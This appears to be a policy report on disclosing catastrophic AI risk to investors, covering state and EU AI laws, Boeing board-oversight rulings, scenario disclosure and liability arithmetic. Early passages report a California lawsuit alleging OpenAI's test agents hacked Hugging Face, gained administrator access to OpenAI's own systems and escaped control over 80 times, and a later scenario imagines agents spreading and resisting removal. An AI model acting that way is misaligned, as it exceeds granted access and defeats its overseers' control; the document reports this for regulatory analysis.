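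*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Under the proposal, developers would have to watch for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face attack, but not an attack on the developer's own systems. California has since alleged that OpenAI's agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems, gaining administrator-level access to critical systems.

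That allegation comes from a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It claims that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure and closely monitored tests, and that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

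No court has ruled on these claims. An OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit singled out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Investors would find such a count useful, but it became public through a lawsuit rather than a safety report, after the Attorney General had served a subpoena.

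California wants the court to order OpenAI to improve its monitoring, secure its test environments, and give up profits from the practices the state objects to. It also seeks $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The penalty would be $200,000 if the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled users separately. California appears not to have collected any penalty under SB 53, so older consumer and nuisance law has so far posed the larger financial threat.

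### What New York, Illinois and the European Union add

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 largely follow California's model but shorten the deadline for reporting incidents. The EU's AI Act also regulates general-purpose models and imposes extra duties on those classified as a systemic risk. Models are normally classified this way because their training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

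| Law | Takes effect | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Main addition to California's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | A state office to oversee developers |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours | A yearly independent audit |
| EU, AI Act | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | Without undue delay | Compulsory model evaluations, and much larger fines |

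New York developers had to begin registering in November 2026, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). In Illinois, incident reports go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

The Illinois audit is the most useful addition for investors. SB 315 is the first state law to require an independent third party to check a developer's compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law also includes rules on publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). An audit makes it harder for a developer to claim safeguards it does not have. But a developer with a weak framework can pass if the auditor checks only whether it follows that framework. An early draft of California's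 bill contained a similar requirement, delayed until 2030 so that enough auditors would be available, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

The EU requires developers to evaluate their most capable models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. It can fine them up to 3% of global annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Anthropic's revenue, a 3% fine would be about $2 billion, which is large enough to matter to investors.

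The three state laws together in effect set a national standard because developers sell the same models nationwide, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Congress could override them, and President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws.

### The White House accord

Trump preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a "statement of principles" that commits them to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The accord also provides for a board committee and an external auditor at each company, the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

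A board committee could make directors examine risks they would otherwise leave to managers, and an outside auditor could tell them when managers' reports were wrong. But no regulator can penalise a company for ignoring the accord, and its promise is so general that a committee meeting twice a year would satisfy it, even without the power to stop a release. Anthropic already had a safety and risk committee.

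Securities law could indirectly give the accord some force. Five of the six signatories are now listed or belong to listed groups. If one of them told investors that an external auditor had approved its controls when none had, the SEC or shareholders could sue over that statement. They generally could not sue merely because the company had never appointed an auditor.

### How far ahead the reports look

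None of the American laws requires a developer to forecast risks over a set number of years. A transparency report describes a model that is about to go on sale, and the confidential summaries cover models used inside the company. Frameworks can cover more distant risks, because their thresholds may describe abilities that no model yet has. OpenAI's Critical level, for example, resembles a scenario because it specifies a future ability and the company's response, but it includes no date or estimate of what the response would cost.

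The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to a forecast. It asks them to estimate, as a range of dates or with probabilities, when they will build a model that exceeds the highest level of systemic risk any of their models has reached. Developers send the full framework containing this estimate to the EU's AI Office, and have to publish a summary only where the public needs one to assess or reduce the risk. If a listed developer published its estimate, investors would know which years of their forecasts should include the cost of stricter safeguards and delayed releases.

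## Boeing and the duty of boards to monitor safety

Company law may oblige a frontier developer's directors to monitor safety, even though California's SB 53 does not require them to read the company's risk assessments. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who make no real effort to monitor the company's central risks. Boeing's shareholders have sued twice, first over two crashes that killed 346 people and then over a panel that blew off in flight.

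### What reached Boeing's board

A 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both times, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had seen signs of the danger in 2012, when a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and judged the result catastrophic.

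Such information did not reach the directors, according to the shareholders who sued them. In September 2021 Morgan Zurn, a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, let the claim against the directors proceed. At that stage she had to accept the shareholders' account, which they had drawn from Boeing's internal records. By that account, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and safety was not a regular item on the board's agenda. Managers' reports on the 737 MAX concentrated on production and sales, and employees' safety complaints had no set route to the board.

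After the first crash, the chief executive assured directors that the plane was safe. The directors held their first call about the crash more than three weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 they postponed an internal investigation until regulators had finished theirs. Zurn concluded that the crash was a red flag, a warning that demanded action, and that the board had ignored it.

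She also held it reasonable to infer that "exculpatory information not reflected in the document production does not exist", as quoted in Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021). If the minutes recorded no discussion of safety, she could assume the board had not discussed it. The directors objected in *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that she had seen only part of the record. The parties settled that November, so neither account was tested at trial.

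The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the shareholders' lawsuit, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing, according to the Associated Press's *Boeing settles with funds that sued after 737 Max crashes* (2021). The money, less legal fees, went to Boeing because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that represented the shareholders, called it the largest cash settlement of such a claim in a Delaware court. By then the crashes had cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021), so the settlement equaled only about 1% of that cost.

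The settlement's other terms included a safety committee of independent directors, different people as chair and chief executive, and at least three directors with a background in aviation, engineering or product safety. Boeing also agreed to create an ombudsperson programme for engineers who work there on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, according to The Columbian's *Boeing board agrees to $237.5 million settlement of 737 MAX shareholder lawsuit*.

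### The duty to monitor

The duty comes from a 1996 case about a health care company whose employees had allegedly broken the law. In deciding whether to approve a settlement in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, Allen (1996) reasoned that directors must try in good faith to make sure they receive timely, accurate information. In the passage that McLaughlin and McGovern (2020) quote, he applied this to both business performance and legal compliance. Later judges have been much less willing to hold directors liable over business performance.

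A shareholder can now sue on either of two grounds:

- The directors made no real attempt to set up a reporting system for the company's central risks.
- They had a system but deliberately failed to monitor it, or ignored red flags.

Both require bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in *Stone v Ritter* (2006) that only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight is enough. Even gross carelessness isn't enough, and many companies' charters excuse directors from paying damages for it anyway.

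For many years such claims almost always failed. *Marchand v Barnhill* (2019) made them somewhat easier to bring. Blue Bell had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria. Three people died, and a total recall almost bankrupted the company, according to Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019). Managers had received alarming test results, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular time to discuss it. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food safety rules and that inspectors had visited its plants. The court unanimously let the case proceed, because compliance by managers did not show that the board itself had tried to monitor food safety, on which the whole company depended.

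Procedure is a further obstacle. The right to sue belongs to the company, so shareholders must normally ask the board to bring the case. They can skip this step if they have specific facts showing that about half the directors or more could not decide impartially, usually because they face a serious risk of liability. Shareholders need these facts before they can question anyone under oath. The claims that courts allow mostly involve extreme facts and follow a disaster, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments*. One example is the revived case over drug distributor AmerisourceBergen's role in the opioid crisis.

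### The door plug

An accident tested Boeing's new system on 5 January 2024. A door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, flew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at 15,000 feet, and eight people had minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to repair faulty rivets nearby. They did not put the bolts back, record the removal or have anyone inspect the work.

Shareholders sued the directors again and lost. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, described a board that had received far more information than the one she had criticised five years earlier.

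| | Before the second crash | Before the door plug incident |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee for aircraft safety | None | Met at least 23 times from January 2022 to July 2024 |
| Safety on the board's agenda | Not regularly | At every meeting |
| News of a serious incident | When managers chose to pass it on | Within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable |
| Result in court | Claim against directors proceeded | Claim dismissed |

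According to a 2023 report to the board, employees were still wrongly certifying manufacturing steps about as often as in 2021, and efforts to stop this had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Other reports covered inexperienced workers, defective parts from a main supplier, and debris left inside aircraft. The shareholders filled 95 pages of their complaint with such reports and argued that nearly all were red flags.

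Zurn rejected this, partly because many of the reports described ordinary manufacturing risks and managers had explained what they were doing about them. Other reports, such as those on debris, had not been shown to be connected to the missing bolts. A red flag must warn of something similar to the harm that followed, and the need to act must be so clear that ignoring it implies bad faith. She also worried that a looser test would turn thorough reporting into evidence against the directors who had asked for it.

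Her reasoning on liability is persuasive, but the case is less reassuring about safety. Boeing's board had a committee, relevant expertise and frequent reports, yet after the incident the FAA still found 97 alleged breaches of its rules. Better information for directors did not ensure that workers replaced the bolts, though it may have prevented other failures that nobody can count.

### Business risk and breaking the law

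Delaware judges distinguish lawful business risks from violations of the law. Shareholders expect directors to take risks, and some sensible risks end badly. A judge who already knows the outcome can't easily tell a bad decision from bad luck. Directors who feared personal liability might also turn down projects that shareholders would want. None of this protects a director who knowingly lets the company break the law, because directors have no discretion to do that.

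In 2009 Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed most of a case against directors of Citigroup, a bank that had lost billions on risky mortgages despite public signs of trouble in that market. In 2022 it dismissed a case against directors of SolarWinds over the hack of that company, because deciding how much to spend on protecting against hackers is normally a business judgment. The judge noted that no Delaware court had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, though he could imagine an extreme case in which a court might.

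This leaves a gap for new technologies. If no law yet forbids a dangerous practice, directors who continue it appear to be taking a business risk, even if it could harm many people.

### Warnings inside an AI developer

A frontier developer is in some ways more like Blue Bell than Citigroup, because most of its revenue comes from one kind of product whose safety is central to the business. If its board had no way to hear from safety researchers, shareholders would have a reasonable claim on the first ground.

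Suppose the board does hear from them, and a senior researcher gives a warning like Evan Hubinger's about extinction and the lack of a plan for superintelligence. A court following the 2026 Boeing ruling would probably treat this as a general risk, because the warning identifies no broken law or specific imminent failure. Directors who questioned the researcher, asked for a plan and then carried on in good faith would almost certainly not be liable, even if they were badly wrong.

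A narrower warning could put the directors at much greater legal risk. Suppose they learn that a model has crossed a threshold in the company's published safety framework, and that executives plan to release it without the promised safeguards. Because SB 53 makes the framework binding, directors who knowingly allowed the release would be letting the company break the law. Frontier AI laws can therefore widen the duty to monitor by turning part of a business risk into a legal obligation, though a developer can limit that obligation by promising little in its framework.

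Past incidents also count as warnings to a board, especially about similar harms. The Hugging Face attack would be a strong warning to OpenAI's directors about agents breaking out of another test, but a weak one about someone using a model to make a pathogen.

A claim would usually fail at a company that merely depends on AI. A retailer may suffer an enormous loss if its supplier withdraws the AI model that manages its stock, but relying on one supplier is lawful. A claim is stronger if the AI does something the law regulates closely. For example, a lender's board would face a serious risk of liability if it ignored repeated findings that the lender's model illegally rejected applicants because of their race.

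### Does a published scenario create a red flag?

A scenario alone would rarely oblige directors to act. If an insurer publishes an estimate that it could operate for only nine days without its main AI model, shareholders learn of a weakness, but the directors may reasonably decide that a backup costs too much. They would have to act if work on the scenario revealed a breach of the law or a disaster already on its way.

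The two Boeing rulings also give directors good reason to discuss a risk that is clearly central to the company. Minutes that recorded no discussion of safety helped the shareholders in 2021, while extensive reports helped the directors in 2026. A careful lawyer would want the board's agenda to include the scenario and managers' plan for dealing with it, because that record would protect the directors whether or not the plan worked.

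Boards have a stronger incentive to avoid the subject when AI isn't obviously central to the business. A board that has never considered losing its AI supplier faces little risk of liability, while a written analysis gives a future claimant something to quote. Delaware strengthened this incentive in 2025, when it limited the records that shareholders can normally inspect to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. Shareholders now find it harder to obtain an alarming estimate if it stays in an executive's email. A legal duty to produce the scenario would prevent boards from avoiding the subject.

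Publication creates more legal exposure under securities law. In December 2024 a federal court in Virginia let shareholders proceed with claims that Boeing had misled investors about its safety oversight. Zurn held that this did not save the Delaware case, because misdescribing oversight is a different wrong from failing to provide it. A company that tells investors its board has examined an AI scenario could therefore be sued if the board never did, which gives the board a modest reason to examine it.

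### Do disclosure rules change who sits on boards?

The closest precedent is a rule in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which was passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The rule made listed companies disclose whether their audit committee had at least one financial expert and, if not, explain why, but it did not require them to appoint one.

Linck, Netter and Yang (2009), in *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on the Supply and Demand for Directors*, found that boards became larger and more independent after the Act, with more financial experts and fewer serving executives of other companies. But the stock exchanges introduced binding rules on directors' independence and financial skills at about the same time, so these changes can't be attributed entirely to the disclosure rule.

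The definition of an expert also mattered. DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?*, studied appointments made before the Act took full effect. Share prices rose when companies appointed accounting experts to the audit committee, but did not react to the appointment of people whose financial experience came from, for example, running a company. The SEC had first proposed a narrow definition centred on accounting, but widened it to include such people after companies complained, so many companies could comply by naming an existing director as their expert.

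Few directors now claim AI expertise, and a disclosure rule would probably lead more of them to claim it. Investors would learn little from those claims if having used AI products in a previous job counted as expertise. The SEC dropped a similar proposal on cyber expertise, so there is no recent test of such a rule.

### Pressure from shareholders and their advisers

Shareholders can press a board without proving bad faith. In 2024, proposals for a report on the use of AI won 37.5% of the vote at Apple and about 43% at Netflix, while a proposal that Amazon create a board committee on AI won about 10%. Investors were evidently more willing to ask for information than to tell a board how to organise itself. In February 2025, Apple's shareholders rejected a narrower proposal about how the company acquires data for AI. All these proposals concerned present uses of AI, so the votes are weak evidence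 that investors want scenarios about distant accidents.

Votes from 2026 are harder to compare with earlier ones. In November 2025, SEC staff announced that they would not rule on most company requests to leave out shareholder proposals in the coming season. This made it easier for companies to keep proposals off the ballot, even before the SEC proposed abolishing the rule that governs them.

Many investors follow proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote. Glass Lewis added a policy on AI oversight to its US guidelines for 2025. It may recommend voting against the directors responsible for that oversight, but generally only after poor oversight has caused material harm to shareholders. ISS, its larger rival, could reach a similar result under its general policy on serious failures of risk oversight. Neither approach puts much pressure on a board before an accident. Glass Lewis plans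 to stop issuing a standard set of recommendations in 2027, so more of its clients will have to decide for themselves what to expect of boards.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could act earlier than courts or proxy advisers usually do, because it can replace most directors without proof of bad faith or actual harm.

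## The regimes compared, and a worked AI scenario disclosure

Existing disclosure rules differ mainly in who decides what a company must report and whether outsiders can check the report. The first table compares what nine of these rules require.

| Rule | What triggers a report | How far ahead it looks | Who sets the scenario | Words or numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US risk factors | A risk that the company considers material | No set period | No scenario | Words |
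| Climate scenarios (IFRS S2) | Every year | The company decides | The company, within limits in some countries | Both, though companies can often omit figures |
| British emissions rule | Every year | Past year only | No scenario | Numbers |
| Year 2000 release | An unfinished assessment, or material consequences if repairs failed | 17 months | The company | Both |
| US cyber event reports | An incident that the company considers material | Past event | No scenario | Mostly words |
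| US mine safety rule | An inspector's danger order, and regular financial reports | Past events | No scenario | Both |
| US bank stress tests | Every year | Two to three years | The supervisor | Numbers |
| British viability statements | Every year | Usually three years | The board | Words |
| California's SB 53 | A new model, or a serious incident | No set period | The developer, through its own danger thresholds | Both |

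The second table shows how the same rules protect companies, who checks the reports, and what effects researchers or regulators have measured.

| Rule | Legal protection | Outside checking | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US risk factors | Safe harbour for forecasts, except in a first share offering | SEC staff, and courts after a loss | Many more companies mention AI, mostly in general terms |
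| Climate scenarios (IFRS S2) | Varies by country; three years in Australia | Varies by country | None isolated; about one large company in ten disclosed its resilience under the earlier voluntary framework |
| British emissions rule | No forecast to protect | Data for each site were already public | Emissions fell by about 8% |
| Year 2000 release | Safe harbour for forecasts | SEC staff surveys | Worst-case disclosures rose from 0% to 68% of companies surveyed |
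| US cyber event reports | Delays for national security or public safety | SEC staff | Fewer than one in ten early reports described a material impact |
| US mine safety rule | No forecast to protect | Federal inspectors | Violations and injuries fell by more than 10% |
| US bank stress tests | The supervisor makes the published estimates | The supervisor | Tested banks' shares moved by 2.75% on average over three days |
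| British viability statements | A board may explain why it has not complied | Reviews by the FRC | None established |
| California's SB 53 | Covers reasonable statements made in good faith | State officials, but no compulsory audit | Too new to measure |

Four of these rules, on British emissions, mine safety, bank stress tests and the Year 2000 problem, have clear results. In each case, a public authority asked many companies the same specific question and gave them little room to call the subject immaterial. With risk factors, cyber reports and viability statements, the company judges what is material, and investors have learned less from them.

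This comparison is only a rough guide, because the rules differ in many ways and nobody can tell which feature produced the results. None of the four regimes covers more than about three years ahead. A rule on long-horizon AI risks would therefore be an experiment, even if it copied everything that worked.

There is good evidence against letting companies choose which topics to disclose. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of them. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged that AI might pursue aims that conflict with people's. They recommend that every company report on a standard set of risks, add those to which its industry is most vulnerable, and state what it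 is doing about each. The SEC advisory committee's weaker proposal of December 2025 does not expressly call for disclosure of AI risks, as The D&O Diary pointed out in *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025).

### Three common scenarios

Armour and colleagues want a public authority to write standard scenarios for climate disclosure and update them periodically, though companies could also publish their own. The case for a common set is at least as strong for AI, where companies have even more freedom to choose a scenario in which the accident is mild.

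*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces six kinds of catastrophe, including cyber attacks and sudden loss of control, step by step from the first hazard to the final harm. An authority could build on this work by choosing a path for each long-horizon AI risk and specifying the steps that affect a company's finances. The figures in this example are invented.

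| Scenario | What happens | What every company must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI agents break out of a test, spread through other companies' systems and resist removal | Regulators halt the model that the company sells or relies on most for six months, without warning |
| Catastrophic misuse | Criminals use AI to disable power grids in several countries | Two weeks without power in its largest market, $500 billion of damage, and a one-year freeze on new models |
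| Sudden economic displacement | AI takes over a quarter of office work within two years | Household spending falls by 8%, and governments tax AI revenue at 10% |

Each company would calculate its losses twice, once for an event next year and once for an event in year 8. The first calculation tests the cash and contracts it has now, and the second tests its plans. A developer that has promised to buy large amounts of computing power in the 2030s might survive a six-month ban next year but not one in year 8.

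The authority would not assign probabilities to the scenarios. It would need to revise the scenarios often, perhaps every two years, as AI changes. Every company would also run a reverse stress test, which could reveal dangers the authority had missed and would give companies a reason to prepare for more than the three published scenarios.

### What a developer and its customers would report

| | Frontier developer | Company that depends on AI |
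|---|---|---|
| Losses in each scenario | Lost revenue, costs that continue, and damages it might owe | Operations that would stop, and the profit lost each day |
| Ability to survive | Cash and insurance compared with those losses | Days until it runs out of cash, with and without a backup |
| Facts from the past year | Near misses, models used internally before testing was complete, and the proportion of computing power spent on safety | Revenue that depends on each AI supplier, and the result of its last trial shutdown |
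| Planned response | Test results that would delay a model, and the cost of the delay | The cost of a backup, and the time needed to switch |
| Role of the board | What directors discussed and decided | What directors discussed and decided |

The emissions and mine safety rules are the best evidence for including facts from the past year, while the loss estimates are closer to bank stress tests.

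A hypothetical online retailer could calculate its exposure without predicting how AI will develop. It has $900 million in cash and, on a normal day, earns $35 million before fixed costs of $30 million. Losing its main AI model would cut those earnings by 80%, to $7 million. The retailer would then lose $23 million a day and run out of cash in 39 days. A backup that restored half of the lost earnings would extend this to 100 days. To survive a six-month ban, the retailer would need a backup that restored about 64%.

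An investor could compare the 39 days with another retailer's figure, and the company's own directors could weigh the cost of a better backup against the loss it would prevent.

The rule should not copy the exceptions in IFRS S2 that let a company omit figures because they are too uncertain. A company could give a range instead. In return, the law could protect honest estimates from private lawsuits for the first three years, as Australia does for climate scenarios. The protection would not cover false statements about tests, incidents or other present facts.

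### What stays confidential, and who checks the rest

Companies should not publish details that would help criminals, such as a method for defeating an AI developer's safeguards or the name of the one system whose failure would stop a bank's payments. They would send the full version to the authority and publish ranges in place of exact results, such as "30 to 90 days" instead of 39 days. As under SB 53, they would have to describe what kind of information they had removed and why.

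An independent organisation could pool the confidential data. In *How Many AI Regulators Has the Pope?* (Nepal News, 2026), Alex Friedman, a former chief financial officer of the Gates Foundation, proposes something similar for large investors. His model is the Insurance Services Office, which American insurers created in 1971 because no single insurer had enough data to price complex risks. Pooled data might show, without identifying any bank, that 40% of banks rely on the same AI model. Regulators and insurers could use that figure, but it would not help an investor choose between two banks.

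Hiring private assessors to check the scenarios would create a conflict of interest. Armour and colleagues explain that a company that pays to have its climate risk assessed benefits from a low estimate, and that investors have no good way to judge the assessor's work. An assessor can't quickly build a reputation for accuracy either, because decades may pass before anyone can compare its forecasts with events. These problems are at least as serious for AI risk.

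Auditors and the authority could instead divide the work. Auditors would check facts such as cash, contracts, incident counts and whether a trial shutdown took place. The authority would compare estimated losses across companies and challenge any that looked too low, as bank supervisors did in 2009. Government AI safety institutes could help write the scenarios and review developers' test results. But Allmendinger and colleagues note that these institutes cannot impose fines, so a securities regulator would have to enforce the rule.

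The rule would also have to cover large private companies. In three public databases of AI incidents, Allmendinger and colleagues linked OpenAI to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. Armour and colleagues warn that if climate rules cover only listed companies, polluting businesses may move into private ownership, and they suggest applying the rules to any company above a certain size. Covering private companies in the United States would probably require an act of Congress, and that law could still face a compelled speech challenge.

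### How a warning changes one company's value

Suppose a frontier developer would be worth $1,000 billion if investors ruled out a ruinous accident. Cash flows after year 8 account for $850 billion (85%) of that value, and an accident in year 8 would end them. Investors initially estimate a 1% chance of such an accident. The developer then publishes its scenarios and near misses, and investors raise their estimate to 5%.

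value = $1,000 billion × [0.15 + 0.85 × (1 − chance of the accident)]

The developer's value falls by $34 billion, from $991.5 billion to $957.5 billion. This drop is 3.4% (0.04 × 0.85) of $1,000 billion. The $850 billion is already a present value, so the calculation needs no separate discount for time.

A fall of 3.4% is slightly larger than the average movement in bank shares around stress test results. The scenarios alone would not cause this fall, because they would show investors only how much of the developer's value an accident would destroy. Investors would need other evidence, such as the near misses, to raise their estimate of the chance of an accident from 1% to 5%. If they had previously put that chance at 10% and the disclosure reduced their estimate to 5%, the developer's value would rise.

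Now suppose that the accident also costs people outside the company $3 trillion in today's money. The developer's value still falls by $34 billion, and it would fall by the same amount if the accident cost outsiders $30 trillion. In both cases, the shareholders lose all the cash flows after year 8, but limited liability lets victims claim only what the company owns, not its shareholders' homes or savings.

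The fall in the share price therefore gives the developer far too little reason to prevent the accident. A developer that cared only about its share price would spend at most $34 billion to reduce the chance from 5% back to 1%. The same reduction would be worth a further $120 billion to outsiders if their losses were $3 trillion, and $1.2 trillion if they were $30 trillion.

Losses on this scale have a precedent. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Ben Gil Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. An accident that ended humanity would be a different case, because all shares would be worthless and no one would be left to value them.

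### Investors who own the whole market

An investor who owns shares in every listed company has more reason to care about the size of the accident. Suppose that a third of the outside harm falls on other listed companies, through damaged property and lost customers. When the estimated chance rises from 1% to 5%, the value of the whole market falls by:

0.04 × ($850 billion + one third of the outside harm)

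This is $74 billion if the outside harm is $3 trillion, and $434 billion if it is $30 trillion. A fund that owned 1% of every company would lose $740 million or $4.3 billion, and in either case only $340 million would come from its shares in the developer. The fund would gain from making the developer safer even if this lowered the developer's profits. But it would not count two thirds of the harm, including most of the value of any lives lost.

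Commentators disagree about whether such investors act on this reasoning. Madison Condon's *Externalities and the common owner* argues that they already use their power to make companies set emissions targets and disclose climate risks, but *Will Systematic Stewardship Save the Planet?* argues that the largest investors, which hold almost 80% of the US stock market, lack the incentives and the competence to make companies cut emissions. Alex Friedman wants sovereign wealth funds, public pension funds and large endowments, which together manage more than $75 trillion, to invest only where companies meet agreed standards of AI oversight.

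Fund managers' fees support the more sceptical view. Suppose the manager in the example charges 0.05% of the fund's value a year. Preventing the $740 million loss would earn the manager only about $370,000 more each year, which would not pay for a large team of AI specialists. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst make a similar argument about index funds in general, and UAO Research (2026) applies it to AI. UAO Research also reports that the most popular proposal on AI governance at Meta's annual meeting in May 2026 won about 27% of the vote. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so even a united group of outside shareholders would have lost. Anthropic's founders have similar power.

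### How liability and insurance would change the sum

Liability matters most for accidents that the developer could survive. Suppose an accident causes $200 billion of harm but leaves the developer's business intact. Shareholders lose nothing if the developer owes nothing, but if it has to pay for all the harm, raising the estimated chance of the accident from 1% to 5% lowers the company's value by $8 billion. Once the damages exceed what the developer is worth, stricter liability makes no difference. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. An AI company may reach that point sooner than its market value suggests, because much of its value lies in employees who can leave and know-how that victims can't easily sell.

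Compulsory insurance would not fill the gap. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that commercial insurers will cover one company for at most about $20 billion, which is 0.7% of a $3 trillion loss. The rise in the estimated chance from 1% to 5% would add about $800 million to the fair price of such a policy, far less than the $34 billion fall in the developer's value.

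Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, sees more promise in what insurers do before an accident. They can inspect a developer, set safety conditions and refuse cover. He recommends compulsory insurance limited to catastrophic accidents, ideally from a specialised insurer that the major developers own together. He would not let a developer comply by insuring itself through its own subsidiary.

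Trout also doubts that the inability to pay is the main reason developers take too little care. He does not think Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for an accident. In his view, the race for market share matters at least as much. If he is right, liability would change developers' conduct less than the arithmetic suggests.

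Other rules could make share prices reflect harm that the responsible developer could not pay for. Ben Gil Friedman proposes that when a developer cannot pay the full cost of a catastrophe, all other frontier developers should cover the remainder, with the riskier ones paying more. This would give competitors a strong reason to read one another's disclosures and object to weak safeguards. Trout suggests that the government could insure against disasters too large for private insurers and charge developers according to their risk. For the largest disasters, this charge would in effect be a tax on risk.

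The table shows how much investors would lose under each rule when the estimated chance rises from 1% to 5%. It assumes that four rival developers are together worth $4 trillion and can pay up to that amount, and that the government's charge equals the expected harm to outsiders.

| Who loses value | Outside harm of $3 trillion | Outside harm of $30 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's shareholders, with limited liability only | $34 billion | $34 billion |
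| Shareholders of all listed companies, if a third of the harm falls on other companies | $74 billion | $434 billion |
| Shareholders of the developer and its four rivals, with shared liability | $154 billion | $194 billion |
| The developer's shareholders, with a government charge | $154 billion | The whole value of the company |

Shared liability raises the limit on what shareholders can lose but does not remove it. The government charge comes closest to making the developer's share price reflect the full harm. If the potential harm is $30 trillion, a 1% chance of causing it would mean a charge of $300 billion, which the developer could afford. A 5% chance would mean a charge of $1.5 trillion, and the developer would have to either make its models safer or shut down. But nobody can reliably distinguish a 1% chance from a 5% one, and the charge would give the developer a strong reason to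 hide its near misses.

The nuclear industry offers a more modest precedent. In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposed making the AI developer alone liable for a catastrophe, whether or not it was at fault. The developer would have to buy insurance, and its liability would be capped at an amount well above what it could pay itself.

### Are the scenarios only speculation?

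No one knows whether or when AI agents will force a six-month ban, but a company does not need to predict one to report on a common scenario. The retailer can calculate its 39 days from its cash, its costs and its dependence on one model, all of which it can measure. Uncertainty is a bigger problem in the displacement scenario, because a company's sales would depend on how the whole economy responded, so investors should expect wide ranges there. Partnership on AI acknowledges in its draft guide that many AI risks do not suit numerical measurement.

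Some experts also think the danger is near enough to concern ordinary investors. In a study by Saeri and others, 272 specialists in AI risk judged the 24 kinds of risk for 2025 to 2030. The specialists thought that 18 of the 24 each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as over a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, if companies and governments carried on as usual. These estimates are a reason to ask companies about their exposure, but they are a poor basis for an official probability because they are opinions about events with no track record, from people who chose to study the danger.

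This uncertainty can become a legal obstacle in the United States, where courts have rejected SEC rules because the agency had not adequately measured their costs and benefits. Armour and colleagues point out that companies can easily calculate the cost of climate disclosure, while the benefits arrive later and are spread across society. They favour letting regulators use the best available estimates, with a commitment to revise them. For AI, a regulator could begin by requiring scenario disclosure from a random sample of companies, which would also show whether the scenarios affect prices or board decisions.

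### Would companies turn them into boilerplate?

Companies rarely add substance to their AI risk disclosures, even after an incident. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 845 incidents of a type the company had already warned about. After 45% of them, the company's next regular report repeated the earlier warning unchanged. After another 44%, the wording changed but added nothing about that type of risk. Only 2.7% led to a revision that mentioned the product, technology or harm involved.

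Required figures are harder to reduce to standard wording. If the retailer doubles its dependence on one AI supplier, it can reuse last year's paragraph about supply risks, but it can't honestly reuse the 39-day figure. Descriptions of the board's discussions and the company's planned response would still tend to be boilerplate. A regulator could limit this by requiring companies to disclose specific decisions, such as how much they spent on a backup, instead of a general account of their oversight.

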